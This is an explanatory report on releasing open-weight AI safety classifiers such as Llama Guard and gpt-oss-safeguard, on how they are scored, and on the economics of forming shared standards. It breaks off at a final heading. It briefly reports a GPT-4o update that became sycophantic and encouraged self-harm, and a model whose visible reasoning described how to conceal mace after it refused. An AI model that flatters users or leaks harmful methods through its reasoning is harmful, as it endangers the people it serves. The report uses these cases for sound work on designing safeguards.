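# Publishing Safety Mechanisms and Forming Shared Standards in Open-Source AI

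## What is published, and what counts as a shared standard

Developers who release an AI model for anyone to download often publish safety mechanisms with it. The most familiar is the safety classifier, usually a smaller model, which labels a prompt, a response or an image as allowed or not allowed. A developer may also publish the written safety policy that defines which content to flag, the hazard categories behind that policy, the tests it ran, and an account of the safety choices it made in training. Many of these developers expect other companies to adopt the same tools, report faults and suggest changes, until the field has common definitions and ways of working.

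### Open weights and open source

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A model is open-weight when its weights are public. Anyone with the weights, code to run them and adequate hardware can operate the model without contacting its developer.

Open source is a stricter idea. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may keep the data itself private if it cannot legally share it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers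 who tested the definition found that a handful of models met it, including Pythia and OLMo from two non-profit laboratories, and that Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok did not.

In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers (2026) called the meanings of "open source" and "open weights" contested and proposed four labels. The top two, "Open Source AI with Open Data" and "Open Source AI", both require the training code. "Open Weights AI" covers weights and running code under an open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" covers the same files under a licence that restricts their use. In RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, an analyst applied the labels to 40 prominent downloadable models and classed half as open weights, half as weights available, and none as open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts,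 counts any model with downloadable weights as open-weight, whatever its licence. This broader definition is more useful for safety questions because a licence does not stop a copy from running.

A developer who hosts a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this for that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads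 a month. Legal terms are also a weak safeguard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

A classifier that runs alongside the model is especially easy to lose, since whoever installs the model can leave the classifier out. Casper and colleagues still think such filters are very valuable to release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the governance organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists three benefits: filters prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems. Nearly all of that benefit depends on people who want the filter to work, so any standard that grows out of a published classifier will bind only cooperative developers.

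### Where a safety classifier sits

An application built on a language model can use an input classifier, an output classifier or both. An input classifier checks the user's prompt before the model receives it. If it labels the prompt unsafe, the application can refuse, log the request or pass it to a human reviewer. An output classifier checks the model's response before the user sees it. It normally receives the prompt as well, because a response such as "yes, mix them in equal parts" may be harmless cooking advice or dangerous instructions, depending on the question. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report, describes an open-weight classifier from the company Astroware AI that checks only prompts, while Meta's Llama Guard checks both prompts and responses. Checking the prompt stops a harmful request before the model processes it or triggers an action through a connected tool, but it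 cannot catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

Safeguards also differ in when they check a response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc" for those that wait for the complete text. A streaming safeguard checks the response while the model is still producing it, so the application can cut it off midway.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning is another text to check. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of labelled examples for testing classifiers, gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model refused in its final answer, but its reasoning had already described ways to conceal the can. An application that displayed the reasoning but checked only the answer would have shown the user those methods.

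### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an application receives 1,000 prompts, of which 100 violate its policy, and its classifier flags 125.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Allowed by the policy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate the policy, here 80 / 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier flags, here 80 / 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.71, which papers often write as 71. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 prompts would have perfect recall but 10% precision, so its F1 would be 18, while an ordinary average would be 55.

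Papers also report the false positive rate, the share of allowed items that the classifier wrongly flags (45 / 900, or 5%), and the false negative rate, the share of violations it misses (20%). A classifier with a low false positive rate can still annoy users often. In the table, it flags only one allowed prompt in twenty, but more than a third of its flags are wrong. Developers have to choose which error to reduce. The larger of the two HaloGuard models has a slightly better average F1 than the smaller (92.0 against 90.9), which its developers attribute to precision rather than recall.

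A classifier's F1 score depends on the share of violations in the test. If the same classifier, still with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, is given 500 violations and 500 allowed prompts, its precision rises to 94% and its F1 to 86. In TRACE, 57% of the prompts are unsafe, a far higher share than an ordinary chatbot is likely to receive. The score also depends on which text the classifier checks. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, was one of 18 classifiers that Wu and colleagues ran, and it reached an F1 of 86 on prompts, 70 on final responses and 60 on reasoning.

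Every score in the table also measures agreement with whoever decided which prompts violate the policy. HaloGuard's developers reviewed the harmful prompts their classifier had apparently missed and concluded that most had been mislabelled in the tests. They had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but any score of this kind depends on the labellers' judgment.

### What people can come to share

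Calls for "a standard" in this area can refer to different things. One is vocabulary, meaning the names and definitions of hazards. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which compares several classifiers, lists 14 hazard categories for Llama Guard 3, aligned with those of the industry consortium MLCommons. It lists four for Google's ShieldGemma: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. HaloGuard has 46 policies, 17 of them for harmless content, and 2,940 subcategories.

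People can also share tests, which are fixed collections of labelled examples with a scoring rule. HaloGuard's developers used seven public ones. Sharing software and weights lets different companies run the same file. Working practices are looser standards, such as filtering both prompts and responses, or publishing a model card (a document on a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits) with each release.

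Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the rest. Two companies can run identical weights but act on different categories. Two classifiers can use the same category names but label the same prompt differently. A whole industry could filter its models' responses and share nothing else. But agreement on one sometimes leads to agreement on another. According to the project notes of Meta's *Purple Llama*, Meta optimised Llama Guard 2 for a policy that MLCommons had just published, so the model's weights reflect the consortium's vocabulary.

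### De facto, by consensus, by law

A de facto standard is one that most people use although no organisation has formally adopted it. A consensus standard is a document that an organisation has adopted under a stated procedure for resolving objections. A legal standard is one that a legislature or regulator has made binding. The Open Source Initiative gives examples from programming languages: Python is a de facto standard, while C has a version standardised by ANSI, the American standards institute. The Initiative calls ANSI C "de jure" (literally "by law"), but no law obliges programmers to write it, so it is a consensus standard in the sense used here.

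In practice, legal requirements and voluntary standards mix. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the Code of Practice detailing those duties is non-binding, and companies choose whether to sign it.

Formal backing does not guarantee that a standard will be used. The Open Source Initiative developed its definition of open-source AI with volunteers and collected endorsements for it. Two years later, in RedMonk's assessment, adoption was minimal and "open weights" had become the de facto term, mainly because no competitive model met the stricter definition. Seven governments back the G7's labels, but the labels are not binding.

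A "best practice" is a way of working that informed people recommend because they have grounds to think it produces better results than the alternatives. There can be good grounds for a practice that hardly anyone follows, and a standard can exist without them. For technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that best practices are "not yet established" and that developers' approaches vary widely. Tse and colleagues nevertheless use the term for releasing a safety classifier together with a technical report, benchmarks and weights. This is sensible advice, but they offer it as an example and do not measure how much harm it prevents.

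Wide adoption of a safety mechanism adds little evidence that it works when developers copy one another without checking results. A company may pick a classifier because it is free, came first, or belongs to the same family as the model the company already runs. Llama Guard is among the most widely used designs, according to HaloGuard, but a developer who chose it for its popularity would have done badly on the TRACE prompts. The original version scored an F1 of 40, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 73, and the newer, larger Llama Guard 4 scored 67, while the best classifier, PolyGuard-8B, scored 91. Some of that gap may come from a mismatch between the hazards Wu and colleagues labelled and those Meta trained for.

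Tests can spread in the same way. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, about safety work in 2024. From 110 responses, they reported that the community did not trust current benchmarks and most wanted better safety evaluations. Wide use can also make a flaw more harmful. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, one flaw makes them all fail together, and a shared classifier poses the same risk.

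### The expectation behind Purple Llama

On 7 December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama, an umbrella project for open safety tools. The first releases were Llama Guard and CyberSec Eval, the latter a set of tests for whether a model suggests insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta promised permissive licences for research and commercial use, and called this a major step towards collaboration and towards "standardizing the development and usage of trust and safety tools". Meta also recommended that developers filter all inputs and outputs, named partners that included Microsoft, Google Cloud and Nvidia, and asked readers for their input.

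The "permissive" licence was the MIT licence, which allows almost anything, for the tests, but Meta's own Llama 2 Community License for Llama Guard. Meta also wanted developers to customise Llama Guard to their own uses, and its later page, *Llama Protections*, states that no one-size-fits-all guardrail exists. If every developer adjusts the definitions of harm, they may come to share software or a habit of filtering without agreeing on what is harmful.

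The expectation also depends on a sequence of events. A developer releases a tool, others use it, some of them report what went wrong, the steward (the organisation that maintains the tool) revises it, and over successive versions people converge on the same definitions, tests or practices. The sequence can stop at any point. A release may lack the documents outsiders need to criticise it, and a download does not prove that anyone used the tool.

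A day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that Meta's accompanying guide mentioned prompt injection only once and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. He was disappointed to find this in a project about trust (Willison, 2023). The term refers to attacks that insert an outsider's instructions into the text a model processes. Willison was commenting on a public document, but faults that appear only inside a running application are harder for developers to learn about, because they can no longer see how people use a model once they give up control of its weights.

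The maintainer of an open guardrail can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the old copies, so an update may leave users spread over several versions with different categories. Competing guardrails also make it harder to converge on a shared standard. The survey by Spisak and colleagues came with a list of open guardrails that already included ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian alongside Llama Guard, and IBM had built its classifier around its own catalogue of risks.

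## Working out which kinds of agreement are possible

A developer who wants a common list of hazards can publish one and hope that others adopt it, or try to negotiate one with them. Sometimes neither will work, because the others gain too little from agreeing. Economists studying products such as telephones and computers worked out how to tell these situations apart in the 1980s, and much of their reasoning applies to safety classifiers.

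### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a preferred set of hazard categories, and each must choose a set without knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same set, each gains m, because they can share test examples and compare results. A developer that uses its preferred set also gains c, whatever the other does, because that set already fits its users and software. The table gives the payoffs for m = 4 and c = 1, with A's payoff first.

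| | B uses A's set | B uses B's set |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's set | 5, 4 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's set | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |

If both developers use A's set, B gets 4. B would get only 1 if it switched back to its own set while A didn't switch, so it stays. A has no reason to switch either. The same reasoning holds when both use B's set. Each shared choice is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by switching alone. But the developers prefer different equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one they will reach.

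The game has a third equilibrium, in which each developer chooses at random. Let p be the probability that a developer insists on its own set. Insisting earns c for certain, plus m if the other gives way, for an expected c + m(1 − p). Giving way earns m if the other insists, for an expected mp. A developer will randomise only if these expected payoffs are equal, so p = (m + c) / 2m, which is 5/8 here. The developers end up mismatched 53% of the time, either because both insist (25/64) or because both give way (9/64). Each can expect 2.5 points, so both would do better by agreeing on either set, since even the developer that gave way would get 4.

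If c rises to 5, B still gets 4 when both use A's set, but could get 5 by going back to its own. B leaves, and A would do the same if both used B's set, so no shared choice is stable. In general, the developer that gave way gets m but could get c alone, so a shared choice lasts only if m > c. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of research on standards, uses a slightly more general game with the same condition, that both using a rival's version must be worth more to a player than each using its own.

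Even with c = 5, the two developers would have more points between them if they shared (9 and 4, for a total of 13) than if they went separate ways (10). Sharing gives the higher total whenever c lies between m and 2m. If A gave B something worth between 1 and 4 points for as long as B used A's set, both would gain. A could offer money, relabel B's old test data, or adopt B's format for reporting results, for example. When c is above m, publication alone will not produce agreement, and a negotiation can succeed only if the parties have something to trade.

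### When publication is enough

Publication lets one developer move first. If A releases its categories and visibly commits to them, for instance by training a classifier on them, B must choose between 4 and 1, and takes the 4 without the two needing to meet. This works if m > c, B believes A won't change its mind, and B hasn't already committed to something else. If A and B publish in the same month, they face the original problem again, but each now has a public commitment to defend. Publication should also be enough when nobody has a strong preference, because then people mainly need one version to refer to.

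Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared negotiation with this kind of leadership. In their committee model, the parties talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice, while in their market model they don't talk, and coordination succeeds if one party chooses first and the other follows. The committee was slower but more likely to reach agreement, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A hybrid in which the parties negotiate but may also act alone did better than the committee. This offers some encouragement to a developer who wants to release a classifier while talks about its categories continue.

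The committee in this model is a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out until one concedes. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) points out that when the two sides are evenly placed, tossing a coin at the start works better than holding out. In the game above, a coin toss would give each developer 4.5 points on average. But a coin is as likely to pick the worse proposal as the better one. Farrell and Simcoe therefore built a version in which the proposals differ in quality and each side knows only the quality of its own. The side with the better proposal holds out longer, so the better proposal wins, but only after a delay.

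The length of the delay depends on "vested interest", which is the winner's share minus the loser's, divided by the loser's. With payoffs of 5 and 4 this is 1/4, or c/m. Doubling c doubles how long a side with a given proposal will hold out, and as c approaches zero, so does the delay. Whether agreement can last therefore depends on how m compares with c, and the ratio between them affects how long agreement takes to reach. Safety developers may be slower to agree than this model predicts, because its players earn nothing until they agree, while a company can keep using its own categories during the talks.

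Farrell and Simcoe found that letting a neutral party break deadlocks could improve on both the war of attrition and the immediate coin toss, even if that party knew nothing about the quality of the proposals.

### How long negotiation takes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a voluntary organisation whose working groups write many of the standards the internet runs on. Anyone may submit a draft, and the working group's chair decides whether it has "rough consensus", which means the support of well over half of the active participants. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used the IETF's public archives to test whether commercial conflict slows agreement. The IETF began as a largely academic and government forum, but about half of its participants came from the private sector in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001.

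In the manuscript of the article, Simcoe (2010) followed 2,601 IETF drafts from 1993 to 2003, all revised at least once. Drafts that became proposed standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final version. Documents that the IETF published without endorsing took 595 days. Another 933 drafts expired unpublished.

Standards may be harder to write than other documents, which could explain the 179-day gap without any conflict. Simcoe therefore looked at how the gap changed with the membership of the working group. Both kinds of document go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but only standards specify what companies should build, so companies have little reason to fight over unendorsed documents. He measured commercial interest by the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net. Each extra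 percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 percentage points over the period, which works out to nearly eight more months for a typical standard.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors moved contested proposals onto the unendorsed track. The effect was largest for protocols near the applications that companies were selling, and roughly zero in some other areas. Some of the delay may also have been useful, since in Simcoe's model some waiting is worthwhile because proposals improve. He did not try to measure how much delay harmed internet users.

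Negotiations over AI safety classifiers resemble the later, commercial IETF more than the early one, because many of the likely participants already have products built around their own categories. Developers could borrow the IETF's practice of publishing without endorsement. The IETF once published proposed changes to how computers handle network congestion as an experiment, and the ideas later became a candidate standard. A developer could likewise release a hazard list as an experiment, let others try it, and ask for endorsement once people have some experience with it.

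### Many adopters and critical mass

With more than two developers, the value of a shared set depends on how many others use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gave the standard account of products with this property. The effect can be direct, as with a telephone, which is more useful when more people have one, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. For a hazard taxonomy, the indirect effect is probably larger, because other people will label more test sets and training examples with a list that more developers use.

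Suppose that each other adopter adds 0.5 points to the value of joining, and that switching subtracts 5. When n others have joined, a developer gains 0.5n − 5 by joining too, which is positive only if n is more than ten. Among 100 developers, it is stable for nobody to join, because the first to do so would lose 5. It is also stable for all of them to join, which leaves each 44.5 points better off than if nobody had. The critical mass is eleven, because once that many have joined, every remaining developer gains by joining.

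Developers usually have to decide before they know how many others will join, so their expectations matter as much as the number who actually do. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers first guess how large each firm's network will be, and an outcome is an equilibrium only if the guesses turn out right. The same costs and tastes can therefore support several outcomes. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. Listing partners at launch, as Meta did for Purple Llama, can similarly help a tool spread before anyone has used it.

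A platform can carry a published set past the critical mass by making it the default. If a hosting service switches the set on for eleven developers, the twelfth has a reason to join even though none of the eleven chose it. The service may also do the integration work, which reduces the effort of switching. If that effort falls from 5 to 1, joining is worthwhile once three others have joined. A large first mover has a similar effect. If one company's adoption is worth as much to the others as eight ordinary adoptions, because it releases a lot of labelled data, only three more developers have to join before the rest will follow.

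None of this depends on how good the set is. Its adoption may also be hard to undo, because once all 100 developers use it, a developer who switched alone to a better set would lose 49.5 points of matching.

Switching costs differ between developers in practice, so adoption can spread one developer at a time. Suppose the steward uses its own set, each existing user adds 0.5 to the value of joining, and three other developers face switching costs of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4. The first joins for a benefit of 0.5, the second for 1 and the third for 1.5. If the next-lowest cost is 3, adoption stops at four users, because they are worth only 2 to the next developer. A steward in that position might do better to work on that developer's integration problem than on publicity.

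The fixed 0.5 per adopter is a simplification. In Katz and Shapiro's model, each additional user adds less than the one before. If the first thirty adopters provide most of the benefit, two groups of fifty may have no reason to merge, and the field can stay split among two or three vocabularies.

### File formats, test reports and definitions of harm

The economists did not study safety classifiers, so any values of m and c for these classifiers are guesses. We can still say roughly which parts of a published mechanism have a high c.

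File formats have the lowest stakes. Few developers care whether a classifier returns a word, a number or a structured record, so publishing a format should usually be enough. Several formats may still survive. Farrell and Simcoe's survey gives the example of digital images, where JPEG, GIF, TIFF and PNG all persist because they make different trade-offs between image quality and compression. Converters make this variety tolerable, and they are much easier to arrange than a standard because, as Katz and Shapiro observe, every firm joining a standard has to consent to it, whereas one firm can build an adapter by itself. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's.

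Test reports are harder to agree on. Buyers would gain a lot if every supplier reported the same measures on the same test, but suppliers write the reports, and each wants to show the results that favour it. A developer whose classifier has high precision and mediocre recall will want to emphasise precision, and one that did badly on a popular test will argue for another. Agreement should come first on matters that give no supplier an advantage, such as naming the exact version of the test and of the classifier. Committees often settle for a partial standard of this kind. Farrell and Simcoe describe "frameworks" that fix the points on which members can compromise and leave the others open. A large customer could go further by demanding the same report from all its suppliers. Walmart played an important part in standardising radio-frequency identification chips, which are used to track goods,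 by committing to one specification.

Definitions of harm probably have the highest c. A homework helper for children and a chatbot for doctors need different rules on sexual content, and a company that gives up its own rule will block too much or too little every day. Its legal duties and convictions about what is harmful raise c further. But m is modest, because two companies can run their services side by side under different rules. For many pairs of developers, c is likely to exceed m. Publishing a definition will not make those developers share it, and a committee may work for a long time before discovering that they won't.

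That applies more to some hazards than to others. Where law and opinion already largely agree, as they do on the sexual abuse of children, c is small and definitions should converge. Names should also converge sooner than boundaries, because a company can easily adopt a shared name while keeping its own rule. Converters are less useful for categories than for files. A developer can merge several narrow categories into a broad one with a simple table, but splitting a broad category requires relabeling every example.

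A steward should therefore not ask others to accept a whole taxonomy. It will probably get further by offering the file format and category names as they are, negotiating over the test report, and letting each adopter move the category boundaries to suit its users' needs.

### Where the model could mislead

The game assumes that both developers gain from a match, but some may prefer to be different. In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) first consider whether a firm wants its product to be compatible with its rivals' at all. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would benefit society, because smaller rivals would take some of their customers. Such firms can refuse to join a standard, and can sometimes block adapters too. When Atari built an adapter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games,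 Nintendo stopped it by asserting its rights over an encryption chip. A company that sells a classifier with unusually detailed categories may likewise not want rivals to use them. A permissive licence is useful evidence of a developer's intentions, because it means the developer has given up the power to stop rivals from building on the release.

The value of matching may also be very small. A company that filters its own chatbot does not send the labels to anyone, so it loses nothing directly by having unique categories, though it would gain a little from common test sets and from hiring people who already know the scheme. If each other adopter is worth 0.02 to such a company instead of 0.5, and switching still costs 5, it will not join until more than 250 others have. Matching is worth more where labels pass between organisations, as when an application developer replaces one supplier's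 classifier with another's or two companies pool reports of misuse. The IETF's standards are an extreme case, because computers that follow different protocols may be unable to communicate. A classifier with private categories still works, so its owner has less reason to concede than the companies in Simcoe's data had.

The last assumption is that c stays fixed, but people sometimes change their minds in a discussion. In Farrell and Simcoe's model of committees, a developer would concede at once if it knew that the other's proposal was sufficiently better than its own, which with payoffs of 5 and 4 means more than a quarter better. Developers without a vested interest could settle the matter by telling each other how good their proposals were, but a vested interest gives each a reason to exaggerate, so holding out becomes the only convincing evidence of quality. A public test that neither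 side controls could replace some of that waiting, at least on questions a test can answer, such as whether labellers apply a definition consistently. It cannot settle how much offensive speech a service ought to allow. Discussion can also make agreement harder, for example if two developers who both have a category called "harassment" compare their examples and find that they have been flagging different things.

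## Choosing which kind of safety classifier to release

A steward that expects adopters to want their own definitions of harm has to decide how much of its own definition to build into the classifier. Meta trained Llama Guard, released in December 2023, on a fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies whatever written policy the user supplies with each request. Both are open-weight language models that could filter the same chatbot. But widespread use of Llama Guard as released would also spread Meta's categories, while developers could all adopt gpt-oss-safeguard and still disagree about what is harmful.

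### Llama Guard

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) sorted harmful content into six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. They wrote this list themselves because they found no standard one, and called it a sample.

For training data, Meta's researchers took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. One of Meta's models wrote the responses, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's red team, the staff who attack its models to find faults, then labelled each prompt and response as safe or unsafe and chose a category. This gave the researchers 13,997 prompt-response pairs. They used three quarters to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, a general model with seven billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. The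 categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

Llama Guard takes as input a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, the output format, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's response. It returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories, such as O3. An application can also use the probability that the first word is "unsafe" as a score, so a cautious service can block at a lower score than a permissive one.

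Because the list of categories is part of the input, a user can replace it. Inan and colleagues prepared the model for this by altering some of the training examples. In some, they deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others, they deleted the category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe", so the model had to use the list. They also shuffled the numbering to stop the model from memorising which number meant which category.

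To test this, they ran Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus two to four examples of each. OpenAI's own moderation classifier scored 0.856. Replacing the list worked but made only a small difference, probably because the two companies worry about many of the same things. The test did not measure how Llama Guard would handle a subject that neither company had thought about.

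A user can also fine-tune Llama Guard on new labels. On ToxicChat, a public collection of real chatbot prompts, Llama Guard fine-tuned on a fifth of the training examples matched Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and tested each version within a single list of categories, even after switching to the MLCommons categories.

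### gpt-oss-safeguard

A traditional classifier learns to imitate the labels that people have given to thousands of examples according to a policy, but it isn't given the policy itself. Llama Guard is a partial exception because its input includes short descriptions of its categories, but it learned the boundary between safe and unsafe content from Meta's labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes the full policy and the content as separate inputs. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a decision in the format the user requested. OpenAI made two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models.

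The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model labelled content under a policy and was rewarded when its labels matched the judgment of human experts. OpenAI can now change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts the policy after seeing which risks appear in practice.

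OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results, as percentages, on three test sets. In OpenAI's internal test, the model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if it labels it correctly under all of them. The other two are ToxicChat and the moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022.

| Model | Several policies, accuracy | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
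|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

An accuracy of 46.3% understates how often the model is right on each policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about the same. The additional training helped most on this test, where the larger model gained nearly 14 points over gpt-oss-120b, compared with less than three on each public set. The smaller model did as well as the larger one on the public sets, so a user with a single, fairly ordinary policy may have little reason to run the larger model.

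OpenAI states two main limits of its reasoning model. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, especially on complex risks, and reasoning takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to apply to everything on a platform. OpenAI also did not train the model to make its written reasoning accurate or presentable, and warns that it may contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. A moderator can use the reasoning to find mistakes but should check it against the policy before quoting it to a user who appeals.

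### A games forum that wants to flag cheating

One of OpenAI's examples of a specialised need is a video-game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Suppose three users post on a forum for an online shooter. One offers to sell an aimbot, a program that aims for the player. Another complains that an opponent used one and asks how to report him. The third asks for an unlimited-ammunition code for the single-player campaign. The moderators want to remove only the first post.

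None of Llama Guard's six original categories covers cheating. The nearest is criminal planning, but selling an aimbot usually breaks the game's rules rather than the criminal law. The correct label for all three posts is therefore "safe", which doesn't help the moderators. They could replace the list with one category called "cheating", describe it, and add a few examples of posts that do and don't violate it. This would take minutes, but the model's safety training would not have covered the subject. If the results were poor, they could label a few thousand posts and fine-tune the model, but they would have to revise the labels whenever they changed the rule.

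For gpt-oss-safeguard, the moderators would write a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends separate sections for instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The forum's policy might look like this:

- **Instructions:** Return 1 and the rule's code if the post breaks a rule. Otherwise return 0.
- **Definition:** A cheat is software or a technique that gives a player an unfair advantage in multiplayer matches.
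- **Violations:** C1, selling or sharing a cheat. C2, explaining how to avoid detection.
- **Allowed:** Reporting cheaters, discussing anti-cheat software, and asking for single-player codes.
- **Examples:** Four to six short posts close to the line, with the correct answers.

The correct output is 1 and C1 for the advertisement and 0 for the other two posts. If the moderators decide to ban single-player codes too, they can edit a line and run the new policy on last month's posts to see what it would have removed. They should also specify which rule takes priority when two apply, and avoid words such as "usually". According to the guide, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) worked best in early tests, although the model can handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same request slightly reduces accuracy.

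Roblox, a games platform with many young users, offers some evidence of how badly a general list of categories can fit a particular platform. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the company's 25 categories, which include cheating and scams, spam, and directing users off the platform. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 3.5%, compared with 66.3% for OpenAI's general model GPT-4o and 79.6% for the company's own classifier, Roblox Guard. Only five of the 2,872 examples were about cheating and scams, so the scores reflect performance on the whole list rather than on that category.

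Roblox Guard can also work with other companies' categories, but its good result on this test depended on training examples that Nandwana and colleagues generated, largely from Roblox's own policies. Without those examples, its F1 fell to 20.3%. If the forum has the money to produce training data, this result is a good argument for a specialised classifier.

### Reading only some of the messages

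A service can reduce the computing power it uses for reasoning by running a fast filter first. For risks such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to find relevant content, and then Safety Reasoner applies the detailed policy to it. In some cases OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if it finds a problem. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

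Suppose the games forum has a million messages to check, and its filter passes 3% of them to the reasoner. At two seconds each, the reasoner takes about 17 hours to read these 30,000 messages on one machine, compared with 23 days for the full million. To work out the effect on accuracy, suppose also that 5,000 of the million messages break the policy and that the filter passes on 95% of those. The reasoner flags 90% of the violations it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the allowed messages.

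| | Filter alone | Reasoner on everything | Filter, then reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the reasoner reads | 0 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Violations flagged | 4,750 | 4,500 | 4,275 |
| Allowed messages flagged | 25,250 | 19,900 | 505 |
| Precision | 16% | 18% | 89% |
| Recall | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The combination has lower recall than either part alone, because both must flag a violation for it to be caught. But its precision is far higher, because most messages have nothing to do with cheating and the filter removes them before the reasoner can wrongly flag them. The 2% error rate is probably optimistic for the remaining messages, since they look like cheating. At 10%, the combination would wrongly flag 2,525 messages and have a precision of 63%, still much higher than the filter's.

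The filter also makes the forum's policy harder to change. Suppose the moderators add a rule against paying someone to play on your account. If the filter was trained to detect cheat software, it will discard many of the new violations before they reach the reasoner. The moderators would have to update the filter as well, perhaps by training it on a sample of unfiltered posts labeled by the reasoner. Any service that uses two stages should regularly check some of the messages its filter discards, because otherwise it can't measure its recall.

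### Faster classifiers that read policies

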